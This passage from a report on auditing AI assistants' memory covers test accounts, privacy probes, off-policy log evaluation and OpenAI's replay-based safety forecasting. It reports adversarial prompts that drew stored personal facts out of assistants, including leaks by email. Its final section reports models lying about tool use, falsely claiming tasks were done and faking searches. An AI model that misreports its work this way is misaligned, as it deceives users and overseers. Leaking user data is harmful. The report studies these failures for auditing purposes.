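The study did not include a duplicate account, however, so nobody knows how much two identical Republican accounts would have differed. It measured the similarity of two answers by dividing the number of distinct words they share by the number that appear in either. On average, the Republican answers based on memory had a similarity of 0.23 to the Republican answers based on standing instructions, and 0.24 to the Democratic answers based on memory. The Democratic answers based on memory and those based on standing instructions had a similarity of 0.30.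 Shared politics therefore made answers more alike for the Democratic accounts but not for the Republican ones, which could easily happen by chance.

The accounts' histories also differed in more than politics. ChatGPT saved nothing to memory when the researchers repeated the four statements up to ten times. It saved the Democratic view on abortion after an eight-message discussion. It kept arguing against the Republican views, and after 20 messages against diversity programmes and 10 about vaccines, the researchers had to tell it to remember those views. One Republican answer also had a different layout from the rest, and Karadal and Keküllüoğlu suspect that OpenAI had introduced a new style to some accounts before others. Sending the same messages from a second Republican account and collecting several answers to each question would have shown how much of the pattern was due to politics.

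### FORGETMENOT: five assistants and 83 invented facts

Jarin and colleagues studied what assistants store, what they show the user, and what remains after deletion. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot, on free accounts in June and July 2026. They used a language model to help invent two people, each with 83 personal facts in 11 categories, from favourite food to medical history. The facts were plausible but rare, so if an assistant later named an unusual illness, it had probably learned it from the account rather than guessed it.

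In some accounts, the invented user mentioned the facts over about 13 ordinary conversations without asking the assistant to remember anything. In the others, the user pasted in a text, such as an email, that contained the facts and words like "remember", then asked for help with it.

The researchers tested three memory settings: everything switched on, past chats deleted but saved memory kept, and both deleted. They looked at the memory page where one existed, asked what the assistant remembered in general, and then asked about each fact by name. They also used adversarial prompts to try to draw out facts indirectly or under pressure. With three repetitions, this came to about 3,800 conversations, most of them probes. A language model judged the answers, and its judgments matched human labels on 99% of a sample of 500.

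The table gives results for facts mentioned in ordinary conversation. The first three columns of figures are for accounts with saved memory but no past chats.

| Assistant | Facts visible to the user | Facts recalled at least once when asked by name | Share of such questions that revealed the fact | Same share after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% | 35.0% | 26.7% |
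| Gemini | 0% | 30.1% | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Copilot | 0% | 34.9% | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 0.6% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% | about 26% | 13.4% |

On average, asking for facts by name revealed 21 percentage points more of them than the memory page did. The gap was largest for Copilot, which showed the user none of the facts unless asked. Claude had no gap. Asking by name can also miss facts. In one case, Copilot denied having the user's birth date when asked directly, then revealed it in response to an adversarial prompt.

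Copilot showed signs of storing 65.1% of facts from pasted text, compared with 39.8% from ordinary conversation. For Claude, the share rose from 31.3% to 47.0% with pasted text, while for Replika it fell. Claude stored half of the identifiers, such as phone numbers, from pasted text but none from ordinary conversation.

The researchers waited 48 hours after deletion and asked again. Gemini and Claude revealed almost nothing that the user had mentioned in ordinary conversation, while ChatGPT still revealed facts such as a bowel disease and a visa approval. Some correct answers may have been guesses, because a trait like gender has few possible values. Jarin and colleagues report no control account that had never received the facts, which would have measured how often the assistants guess correctly. Guessing can hardly explain a correct answer about a rare disease, but it could account for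 part of the 26.7%.

Copilot's results are harder to interpret. Deletion barely changed its rate for facts from ordinary conversation, but the rate for facts from pasted text fell from 33.3% to 1.9%. Copilot may store the two kinds of facts differently, or deletion may have failed on one account. Twins would help distinguish between these explanations. Either way, an auditor who needs an account with an empty memory should open a new one instead of clearing an old one.

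The researchers also connected Gemini to email. When given adversarial prompts, Gemini put a stored fact into a message to an outside recipient in 31.9% of attempts, and 59 of the 83 facts leaked at least once. These leaks depend on the connection between memory and the product's other tools, so they are a strong reason to test whole products.

FORGETMENOT measures privacy, though, not how often memory leads to harmful advice. It also uses only two invented people, too few to reveal a problem that affects a small share of users.

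### What real accounts contain

Donated records give an idea of how closely such accounts resemble real ones. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* analysed data from 80 ChatGPT users who had requested it from OpenAI under European privacy law and passed it on to the researchers. Only 65 of the users had any memories, 2,050 in total. The researchers matched each memory to the user's message that had triggered it.

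Personal data appeared in 28% of the memories, and 52% described something psychological, usually a wish or goal. OpenAI's policy was not to save sensitive details such as health unless the user asked, yet 35% of participants had health information in memory. A model that compared the memories with the users' messages rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. When one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", the assistant saved a memory that they like Nirvana. Some memories were probably rated too low because the facts came from uploaded files that the rating model did not see.

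The sample favours heavy users because participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, according to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which describes the data collection. Zaman and Hoque (2026) gathered a larger set for *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* in February 2026, from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They excluded only the lightest users, and the median person had 75 conversations. The invented people in FORGETMENOT had only about 13 conversations each, into which the researchers packed 83 personal facts, so their accounts were short and unusually dense with disclosures.

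Zaman and Hoque found personal health data in 21% of conversations, and again ChatGPT had formed more than 95% of memories without a request. Both studies identified requests by searching for words such as "remember", so they may have missed requests phrased differently. Both also predate OpenAI's new memory system of June 2026. They show which memories ChatGPT wrote, but not how those memories changed its later answers. An auditor can use the studies to design more realistic accounts, then use those accounts to test how memories affect the answers.

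### Letting AI agents run the accounts

Building longer histories on more accounts takes a lot of work, but AI agents can do it. Morosini and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on the social network X for 24 days after the US election of November 2024. They wrote 14 personas based on census and survey data and gave each one 80 accounts. GPT-4o read every post in an account's feed and decided, in character, whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

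All 80 accounts of a persona had the same instructions, but the platform saw different profiles. Twenty had the baseline profile, and three other groups of twenty had a different age, gender or location. If π is the agent's way of behaving, s₀ and s₁ are two profiles, and Y is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts, the study estimates:

Δ_π(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

This is the average effect of the profile on a user who behaves in a fixed way. In an ordinary comparison of older and younger people, the two groups would also click on different things. The twenty accounts in each group serve the same purpose as a twin but give a much better estimate of the noise.

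Averaged over all personas, the profile changes had almost no effect. Two of 18 estimates were significant at the 5% level, and neither remained so after correction for the number of tests. Within single personas, 26 of 252 estimates were significant at that level, when chance would produce about 13, and joint tests showed effects on all six outcomes. The same change pushed some personas' feeds one way and others' the opposite way, so the effects cancelled out when averaged. Morosini and colleagues call this part of the study exploratory because twenty accounts are few for so many comparisons.

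A user's profile is harder to separate from their behaviour with an assistant, because the assistant learns about users mainly from what they write. An auditor could give two agents the same instructions except for one fact that they disclose. The assistant's replies would differ, which would make the agents' next messages differ too. The comparison would still measure the total effect of disclosing the fact, but not the effect of the stored memory alone.

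The machine time is manageable. FORGETMENOT took about 400 hours, or a little over six minutes per conversation. Finding a member of the badly affected 2% in the earlier example takes 149 accounts with 14 answers each. If every account first holds 13 conversations, and then gives each answer in a new conversation, the total is 4,023 conversations, or about 420 hours at the same pace. Adding a twin for each account would double that.

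### Blocked accounts and changing products

Opening and keeping the accounts may be harder than running them. Jarin and colleagues had to log in by hand to pass checks that block automated programs. They dropped Grok because its bot detection prevented reliable testing, and Mistral's assistant because its free version allowed only about 25 messages a day. An audit can therefore cover only products whose bot detection and message limits permit it, and these may not be the products that most need auditing. X temporarily locked some of Morosini and colleagues' accounts. They found no sign that the locks affected one group more than another, but an uneven loss of data could have distorted the comparison.

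These audits may also break a platform's terms of service. Morosini and colleagues cite a 2018 American court decision that they read as allowing researchers to break such terms, and they checked their plans with a law clinic. That offers limited reassurance to auditors in other countries, or to those whose accounts the company can close.

Even if an audit keeps all its accounts, the product may change before the audit finishes. Meta AI and Perplexity removed long-term memory while Jarin and colleagues were preparing to test them. The team also began collecting data in the month OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's memory system, so some ChatGPT accounts may have been given the facts under one system and questioned under another. The published results combine data from the whole period.

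Running twins at the same time protects against a change that reaches every account at once, but not against an update that reaches one twin before the other. The auditor may notice such an update only as extra noise. Repeating a few standard questions every week on old and new accounts can reveal that something has changed, but by then the auditor usually cannot go back to the earlier version to finish the test.

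## The case for estimating behaviour from logs

A company can use its logs to find out how many real people have memories that lead to failures, which an auditor cannot learn from tests with invented users. The logs contain real users' messages, the memories included in the model's input and the model's answers. To estimate the failure rate across all users, the company draws logged answers at random and has a judge mark each one as safe or harmful. The answers already exist, so changes to the product during the audit don't affect the estimate.

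When failures are rare, the judge's mistakes can greatly distort the estimated failure rate. If 0.5% of answers are harmful, and the judge catches them all but also flags 1% of the safe ones, the estimate will be about 1.5%. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) scored the quality of answers with a cheap model and treated a stronger model's scores as the truth. The 95% confidence intervals based on the cheap scores contained the true average in none of 50 repetitions. The paper then had the stronger model score a small random share of the answers too, and used the differences between the two models' scores to correct the rest. With this correction, the intervals contained the true average about 95% of the time.

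A random sample describes only the product as it ran. An auditor may also want to know what would have happened with memory switched off or with a different retrieval rule. Each user received one answer under one rule, so the log doesn't show what another rule would have produced. A policy is any rule, possibly random, that maps a situation to an action. Off-policy evaluation uses data produced by one policy, called the logging policy, to estimate how the policy the auditor is asking about, called the target policy, would behave.

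Advertising and recommendation companies developed much of the practice because trying every new idea on live users is slow and expensive. They had their systems make some choices at random and record the odds of each choice.

### Why some choices have to be random

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) shows how an ordinary log can mislead, using a comparison of two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. Yet surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). It looked worse overall because doctors used it more often on large stones, which are harder to treat.

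Memory can create the same illusion. Suppose an assistant uses memory for most personal requests and few general ones, and personal requests are riskier anyway:

| Requests | Failures with memory | Failures without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 36 in 900 (4%) | 4 in 100 (4%) |
| General | 1 in 100 (1%) | 9 in 900 (1%) |
| All | 37 in 1,000 (3.7%) | 13 in 1,000 (1.3%) |

Memory appears to almost triple the overall failure rate, although it makes no difference to the rate for either kind of request. An analyst who knows about the two kinds can measure the effect of memory within each, but there may be other differences that nobody has thought of.

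Now suppose the system made each choice at random, using memory with probability 0.9 for personal requests and 0.1 for general ones, and recorded these probabilities. The analyst can count each failure as 1 divided by the probability of the choice that preceded it. With memory always on, the estimate is 36/0.9 + 1/0.1 = 50 failures in 2,000 requests. With memory always off, it is 4/0.1 + 9/0.9, which is also 50. Both estimated failure rates are 2.5%, so the apparent effect of memory disappears.

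The probability with which the logging policy chose the action it took is called the propensity, and the method is inverse propensity weighting. In general, let s be the situation, which includes the message, the memory and the rest of the state. Let a be the action, and let h be 1 if the answer was harmful and 0 if it was safe. If π₀ is the logging policy and π the target policy, the estimated failure rate under π is:

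V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ hᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ|sᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ|sᵢ)

To see why this works, write H(s, a) for the true failure rate when the system takes action a in situation s. The system takes that action with probability π₀(a|s), so in situation s the weighted failures average:

Σₐ π₀(a|s) × [π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)] × H(s, a) = Σₐ π(a|s) × H(s, a)

The logging probabilities cancel, so the right side equals the failure rate of the target policy. The estimate is therefore correct on average, whatever the failure rates are and however they depend on the situation.

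Estimating a target policy's behaviour from logs requires the logging policy to have some chance of taking every action the target policy might take, a condition called overlap. If the product always used memory for health questions, no weighting of its logs can show how it would have answered them without memory. The propensities (the probabilities of the logged actions) must also be correct, and one request must not affect the outcome of another. Counterfactual logging provides correct propensities by recording the available options and their probabilities at the time of each choice.

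### One thousand requests

Take a simpler case, in which a product uses memory with probability 0.9 for every request. Of 1,000 requests, 900 use memory and 18 of those fail. The other 100 do not use memory, and one fails. The estimates are:

- Memory always on: (18 / 0.9) / 1,000 = 2%
- Memory always off: (1 / 0.1) / 1,000 = 1%

Auditors can use the same log to estimate the failure rate under other policies. If the product used memory for half of all requests, they would weight each failure with memory by 0.5/0.9 and each failure without it by 0.5/0.1, which gives an estimate of 1.5%.

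The first estimate in the list is much more reliable than the second. One more failure with memory would raise the first from 2% to 2.1%, but one more failure without memory would raise the second from 1% to 2%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2% to 3.1% for memory always on, and from almost zero to 5.4% for memory always off. We therefore can't tell from the log whether switching memory off would make the product safer or more dangerous.

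### Three ways to steady the estimate

In practice, a probability of 0.9 won't produce exactly 900 requests with memory. Suppose 120 requests happened not to use memory and all of them failed. The formula would give a failure rate of 120% with memory always off. Self-normalized weighting prevents this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of requests:

V̂ = Σ wᵢ hᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The result is now 100%, as it should be. This version is slightly biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the log grows. It still needs overlap and correct propensities. Bottou and colleagues warn that it gives wrong results when the log contains little exploration of some situations, because dividing by the weights treats the unexplored part as if it resembled the rest.

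An analyst could also avoid weights altogether by training a model Ĥ(s, a) to predict the failure rate, then averaging its predictions for the actions that the target policy would take. This is the direct method, and it is only as good as the model. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, combine the model with the weights:

V̂ = (1/n) Σ [Ĥ(sᵢ, π) + wᵢ (hᵢ − Ĥ(sᵢ, aᵢ))]

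The first term is the model's prediction under the target policy. The second uses the logged outcomes to correct the model's errors. The estimate is correct on average if either the model or the propensities are accurate, which is why the method is called doubly robust. The analyst should fit the model on separate data that doesn't include the outcomes it will predict.

Suppose that without memory 20 of the 1,000 requests each have a 50% chance of failing and the rest are safe. The true failure rate with memory always off is therefore 1%. The small group should contain two of these risky requests, but by chance it contains four, of which two fail. Simple weighting gives an estimate of 2%. A model that correctly assigns the risky requests a 50% chance of failing predicts two failures in the group, so no correction is needed and the doubly robust estimate is 1%. A model that gave every request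 the same risk would have left the estimate at 2%.

Dudík and colleagues note that companies rarely have perfect estimates of their own systems' propensities, because the systems are complex. Recording the probability of each choice when the system makes it avoids this problem.

Bottou and colleagues propose steadying the estimate another way, by setting very large weights to zero. This leaves out situations that the log has barely explored, but the analyst can calculate how much they could add to the result. The method separates uncertainty that more data of the same kind will reduce from uncertainty that will shrink only if the system randomizes more.

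### How well it worked at Bing and Yahoo

Bottou and colleagues tested their method on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. An advert had to reach a minimum score to appear in the most prominent part of the page. For each page, the system multiplied this minimum by a random number that averaged 1 and usually fell between 0.52 and 1.74. From 22 million pages logged over five weeks, the researchers estimated what would have happened with other minimums. During the same weeks, a second group of pages ran with a minimum about 18% lower, and the measured results closely matched the estimates. The randomization slightly increased the number of prominent adverts and had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

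*Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes an even simpler method, used at Yahoo. For ten days, the front page showed some visitors an article picked at random from about 20, which produced a log of about 40 million events. To evaluate an algorithm, the researchers kept only the events in which it would have chosen the article that the visitor saw. This discarded about 95% of the log, but because every article had the same chance of appearing, the remaining events were a fair sample of what the algorithm would have experienced. Li and colleagues call this method replay, although it generates no new data.

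They used it to evaluate the policy that was serving other visitors at the time. On each of the ten days, the estimated click rate was very close to the live one. But they first had to count repeated views of an article as one, because people probably become less likely to click on an article they keep seeing. In further tests, they also had to allow for business rules that sometimes forced an article onto the page without being recorded in the log. Assistants could have similar hidden rules, such as a safety filter that overrides the memory system, and an analyst who didn't know about them would use the wrong propensities.

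### Why offline gains disappear online

Many researchers evaluate recommenders from logs that contain no deliberate randomness. They hide some of each person's past clicks, then score a system on how well it predicts them. Critics object that people could click only on what the old system showed them. A new system therefore scores well if it resembles the old one and gets no credit for finding something better.

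Information about the hidden clicks can also leak into training. If a researcher hides clicks at random, the system may train on April's clicks and then be tested on March's. It can then appear to predict that a song will become popular because its training data already includes later plays of that song.

Gains measured this way may disappear with real users. In *Offline and Online Evaluation of News Recommender Systems at swissinfo.ch*, Garcin, Faltings and colleagues (2014) found that recommending the most popular stories was the best strategy offline but the worst on the live site.

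The results from Bing and Yahoo answer part of this criticism well. Random choices with known odds give every option a fair chance, and an analyst who fixes the target policy before looking at the test data avoids the leak. But both studies estimated immediate responses. Bottou and colleagues explicitly asked what would have happened if users and advertisers had not reacted. They randomized individual pages regardless of who was looking, so nobody saw extra adverts consistently enough to learn to ignore them or leave for another search engine.

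This limitation matters more for an assistant, because its answer may go straight into the memory it uses next time, whereas an advert affects the next page only indirectly.

### Why long histories break the method

To measure change over months, an auditor has to treat a user's whole history as one observation. Its weight is the product of the weights of all its turns:

W = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T

Suppose a product uses memory in 90% of turns, and the auditor wants to know what would happen if it used memory in 80.5%. The change is modest, and the mean squared weight is only about 1.1 per turn. But if the turns are independent, the mean squared weight of a 50-turn history is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117.

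The effective sample size shows what this means in practice. It is the number of equally weighted histories that would give about the same precision:

n_eff = (Σ W)² / Σ W² ≈ n / (mean of W²)

For 100,000 logged histories, it is 100,000/117, or about 850. After 100 turns, it is about seven.

Larger changes are even harder to evaluate. To estimate the effect of keeping memory always on, the auditor can use only histories in which the product used memory in every turn. After 50 turns, only about 515 of the 100,000 histories qualify. The chance that even one history has memory off in all 50 turns is practically zero.

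Li and colleagues give an extreme example of a related problem. An algorithm looks at its first visitor and then makes either the right choice forever or the wrong one forever, with equal probability. Its average success rate is 50%, but the rate in any single run is either 0% or 100%, however long the run lasts. An assistant that saves a false fact in January and uses it until June behaves somewhat like this, so the number of separate histories matters more than their length, as with test accounts.

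### Keeping a group without memory

A company can avoid multiplying weights by making one random choice per user and keeping it fixed. If it assigns 1% of 100,000 users to a control group without memory, it has 1,000 complete histories for that policy, whether they last 50 turns or 500. The comparison also includes how users change their behaviour in response to the product.

After introducing a personalized feed in 2016, Twitter kept a control group of nearly two million daily active accounts that saw posts in reverse chronological order. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2022) compares this group with accounts that had the personalized feed, and finds that personalization amplified the mainstream political right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. Personalization still affected the control group indirectly,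 because it saw posts by people whose own feeds were personalized. This should be less of a problem for assistants, whose users mostly don't see each other's conversations.

A control group without memory can be small by a company's standards. In the earlier example, memory raised the average failure rate from 0.1% to about 0.5%. With one answer from each user, about 3,000 users with memory and 3,000 without would give the company an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If OpenAI had kept such a group in April 2025, it could have directly compared GPT-4o's sycophancy with and without memory. Users who had switched memory off themselves would have been a poor substitute, because they may also differ from other users in what they ask and how much they trust the assistant.

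Comparing users with a group who don't have memory shows the effect of the whole memory system, but not which part caused it or how a different design would behave. The company must also withhold a useful feature from that group for months. To answer questions about many alternative designs, it still needs to randomise smaller choices within the product.

### From adverts to generated text

Off-policy evaluation works best when the system chooses from a short list. A language model chooses one token after another, so even a short answer is one of a huge number of possibilities. A new model will rarely give exactly the same answer as the old one, but the importance weights compare the probabilities of whole answers under the two models.

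Landesberg and Narayan measured how badly this affects the estimates. They took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people talk to anonymous models, and collected answers from five configurations. Llama 3.3 70B served as the logging policy. The other four were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with different instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a deliberately unhelpful version. The researchers then tried to rank all five by quality, using 13 methods.

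Self-normalized weighting of the logged answers ranked two configurations correctly 38% of the time. Smoothing the weights and correcting the judge raised this to 47%, still below the 50% expected by chance. The best method generated fresh answers from each configuration and reached 94%. Adding weighted log data to the fresh answers did not improve accuracy.

For the three configurations that really differed from the logging policy, the 4,961 logged answers had an effective sample size of only about 20 to 35. Smoothing made the weights more even and raised the effective sample size to more than 80% of 4,961. The rankings were still inaccurate because the log lacked the answers that the other configurations would have given. Only 19% to 49% of the logged answers fell in the range typical of the target configuration, and Landesberg and Narayan advise against relying on logs when this figure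 is below 70%.

Some of the trouble came from errors in the probabilities, which the researchers calculated by feeding each recorded answer back into a model and reading off how likely the model was to produce it. The copy with a different seed should have had an effective sample size of 100%, but it had 26% before smoothing. The researchers could not fully separate this error from the lack of overlap. They also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer this calculation for their chat models, so an outside auditor could not have computed the weights for them.

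*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) avoids these probabilities by comparing the meanings of answers. It converts each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers. It then gives more weight to old, human-rated answers that resemble the new model's answers, and uses them to correct an automatic judge. In the paper's experiments, this was more accurate than ordinary weighting. But the method requires fresh answers from the new model, so it reduces only the need for human ratings. Judging safety by similar meaning is also risky unless the comparison includes what the assistant remembers about the user, as the example of the strict diet shows.

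### Treating memory as the choice

None of these language-model experiments tested memory. Landesberg and Narayan suggest, however, that logs may still be useful when a system chooses between tools, gives short outputs or changes very little. We can reasonably infer that the same applies to choosing whether to use a memory, but experiments have not yet shown this.

In the notation from the beginning, the system retrieves material r, and the model then draws its answer from A(x, r, c). If the auditor changes only the retrieval rule and leaves the model alone, the probability of the answer is the same under both policies. It cancels, and the weight becomes:

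w = π(r | x, m, c) / π₀(r | x, m, c)

Bottou and colleagues used the same cancellation at Bing, where they needed probabilities only for the part of the system they changed. With an assistant, the choice in this calculation can be as small as whether to use a memory, even if the answer is thousands of words long. If the model itself changes, its probabilities no longer cancel, and the problems with generated text return.

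The system must choose between only a few options. If it picks three memories from ten candidates, there are 120 possible selections, and the log may contain few examples of any particular one. A company could instead leave out one retrieved memory at random in a small share of requests. A request from a user with no relevant memories should get the same treatment under both retrieval rules, so the analyst can give it a weight of one, which adds no noise. This refinement comes from Bing, where some searches had no eligible adverts and would have had the same result under any minimum score.

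Today's products may not randomize these choices. If ChatGPT includes the user's profile in every new conversation, as Khemani reports, its ordinary logs contain no comparable conversations without it. A search that always returns the best-matching memories has the same problem, because it gives every alternative a probability of zero. Inverse propensity weighting would not work even with detailed logs of such a system, because the company has to introduce the randomness before it collects the data.

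Even then, leaving a memory out of one request shows only the immediate effect. The user's memory was built under the old policy and would eventually look different under the new one. Measuring that slower effect requires a control group, or going back to weights multiplied over whole histories.

### A health coach with seven users

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) applied the method to small choices around a language model, leaving the model itself unchanged. Seven students talked to a health coach that could search the web, run code on their fitness data and send email, and they rated 280 of the 350 turns. The actions were the choice of tool and the choice between a concise and a detailed style.

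Ozolcer and Bae estimated that always using a tool would score 0.304 on a combined measure of tool success, engagement and satisfaction, compared with 0.044 for never using one. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 0.001 to 0.524 for always using a tool and −0.045 to 0.198 for never using one. The ranking also depends on how the measure combines its parts, which it weights differently for users with high and low health literacy. When Ozolcer and Bae reported satisfaction separately from tool success and engagement, always using a tool scored slightly worse on both than never using one.

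The estimates also differed greatly between users. For people with low health literacy but high confidence in their own abilities, always using tools lowered the estimated satisfaction score by 1.436 standard units. But Ozolcer and Bae divided seven people into four groups, so at least one group had only one person. They present the results as early findings, and the pattern could easily change with more users.

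The coach had not recorded its propensities, so Ozolcer and Bae trained a model to estimate them from the log. The model's probabilities for tool use were off by about 16 percentage points on average. If the coach's choices depended on something about a request that the model missed, the weights could repeat the mistake in the kidney stone comparison. Ozolcer and Bae also evaluated each turn separately and do not claim to know the effect over a whole course of coaching.

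### When users make the choice

Users sometimes control what the auditor wants to study, such as whether memory is on or which model they use. A reader who likes short summaries may pick a model known for them and then rate its summaries highly. The log then makes that model look good, even if most other people would dislike it. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) examines this problem for model choice.

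Jin and Syrgkanis combine the log with a small experiment that assigns models at random and a simulator that runs every model on the same inputs. The simulator shows what each model would write, and the experiment shows how people would judge it. They prove that the experiment and simulator are enough to compare the models under their assumptions. The log is optional but can make the estimate more precise.

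They tested this on news summaries by 20 models, with simulated users choosing among them, and measured the quality lost by recommending the wrong model on a scale from 0 to 1. With 20 randomized observations, the loss was 0.0170 without the log and 0.0128 with the best method that used 2,000 logged observations. With 200 randomized observations, the loss without the log fell to 0.0121, slightly lower than with the best method that used it, so the much larger log was unnecessary.

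The proof assumes that the answer depends only on the recorded input and the chosen model, and Jin and Syrgkanis limit it to single exchanges, with nothing carried over from one to the next. An auditor might meet this assumption for one answer by recording the memory as part of the input. Over several conversations, the user's hidden preferences shape the memory, so the assumption fails.

### Choosing the odds

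A company that randomizes must also decide how much. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) shows that this choice can matter more than the size of the log. In a simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, the target policy used only the ten best. A log of 1,000 observations concentrated on ten promising recommendations gave estimates as accurate as 100,000 observations spread evenly over all 10,000.

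If the company knows nothing about the outcomes or the policies it will evaluate, it should give every option the same probability. If it knows the target policy and has a good idea of the outcomes, the best logging probability is proportional to:

π(a|s) × √μ(s, a)

Here μ is the probability of the outcome the company wants to count. If the company cares equally about two policies, memory always on and memory always off, the best probability for each option is proportional to its √μ. With the failure rates of 2% and 1% from the earlier example, the product should use memory in about 59% of requests instead of 90%. The standard error for always off would fall from 1 percentage point to 0.5, while the error for always on would rise only from 0.47 to 0.58.

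In recommendation, this design also benefits users, because the outcome is something good, such as a user playing a song, and the most informative log includes more of the songs people like. In a safety audit, the outcome is harm, so the same formula leads to more use of the dangerous option. In the earlier example, a badly affected user's answers fail 20% of the time with memory and 0.1% without it, and the most precise design would keep memory on in 93% of that user's requests. A company that knew this much about someone should switch the memory off and accept a less precise estimate.

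For the same reason, a company may refuse to randomize at all where a bad choice could be serious, such as in conversations about eating disorders or suicide. Suppose it always uses memory for 3% of requests, and an auditor wants to estimate the failure rate with memory always off. The other 97% contribute an estimated 1 percentage point to that rate. The exempt requests could contribute anything from 0 to 3 points, so even without sampling error the total could be anywhere from 1% to 4%. An advertiser estimating clicks might accept such a gap, but this one is three times as large as the estimate and covers the requests that a safety auditor most wants to know about. For those requests, the auditor still needs tests that expose no real user to the risk.

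## The case for replaying real conversations through the model under test

Weighted logs work badly for language models because they contain only the old model's answers. An auditor with access to the new model can instead take a real conversation, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. A judge grades the reply. The user never sees it, so the auditor can include requests about suicide or eating disorders that a company might refuse to include in a randomized experiment.

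If sᵢ is a recorded situation and A_new is the model under test, the estimated failure rate is:

V̂ = (1/n) Σ h(sᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ ~ A_new(sᵢ)

As before, h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one. The formula has no weights because every answer comes from the policy under test, so the auditor doesn't need propensities or overlap between the two models' answers. This is why fresh answers did so much better than weighted logs in Landesberg and Narayan's experiments.

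The estimate still assumes that the situations recorded under the old model resemble those the new model will encounter, and that the replay gives the new model the same input as the live product would. For an assistant with memory, that input includes whatever the system has retrieved about the user.

### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

OpenAI has tested replay on ChatGPT conversations, under the name Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

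1. The researchers pick user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations and delete everything after each one.
2. The new model writes the next reply in an environment meant to resemble the product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. A judge with fixed instructions counts each known kind of misbehaviour. Its share of the replies is the forecast.
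5. After the release, the same judge counts the same things in real traffic.

The last step gives the company something that tests with invented users lack: a real rate to compare with the forecast.

The team used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Of the 20 categories they tracked, eleven concern content, such as hate, advice on self-harm, or encouraging a user to depend on the assistant. Most of the other nine concern dishonest behaviour, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to have finished a task. Another GPT-5 model graded only the final reply, though for those nine categories it could also read the model's private reasoning.

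To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, the researchers had it continue conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment. They compared these forecasts with those from two simpler methods. One assumes that each failure will be as common as it was with the previous model. The other uses Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing test, which consists of real prompts that made earlier models fail. Failure rates on this test are much higher than in ordinary use, so the researchers converted them into estimates of real rates, based on how the two were related for past models. Challenging Prompts covers only nine of the content categories.

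### How accurate the forecasts were

Before a release, a company wants to know which failures will become more common. Across three releases and those nine categories, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where the test found no unsafe answers before or after any of the releases and so predicted no change. Without extremism, Deployment Simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and the researchers made the predictions for the other nine retrospectively.

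The forecasts of the rates themselves were usually close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is less impressive here because some failures are hundreds of times more common than others, so even a crude method would get their order roughly right.

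Assuming no change turned out to be hard to beat. For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation was closer to the real rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score for a forecast p, when the judge finds K failures in N real replies, is:

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score means that the real count is less surprising given the forecast. Large errors on common failures affect the average most, so three categories largely decided the result:

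| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's best result is in the first row, where replay forecast almost exactly how much lying about tools would increase. The rate more than tripled. Its worst result is in the last row, for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. That forecast was 21 times too low, and a company relying on it would have expected the problem to shrink when it actually tripled.

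Williams and colleagues point out that Deployment Simulation beat the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These categories matter most for a release decision, but the comparison favours the replay because it selects the categories where assuming no change was most wrong, and nobody knows before the release which ones those will be.

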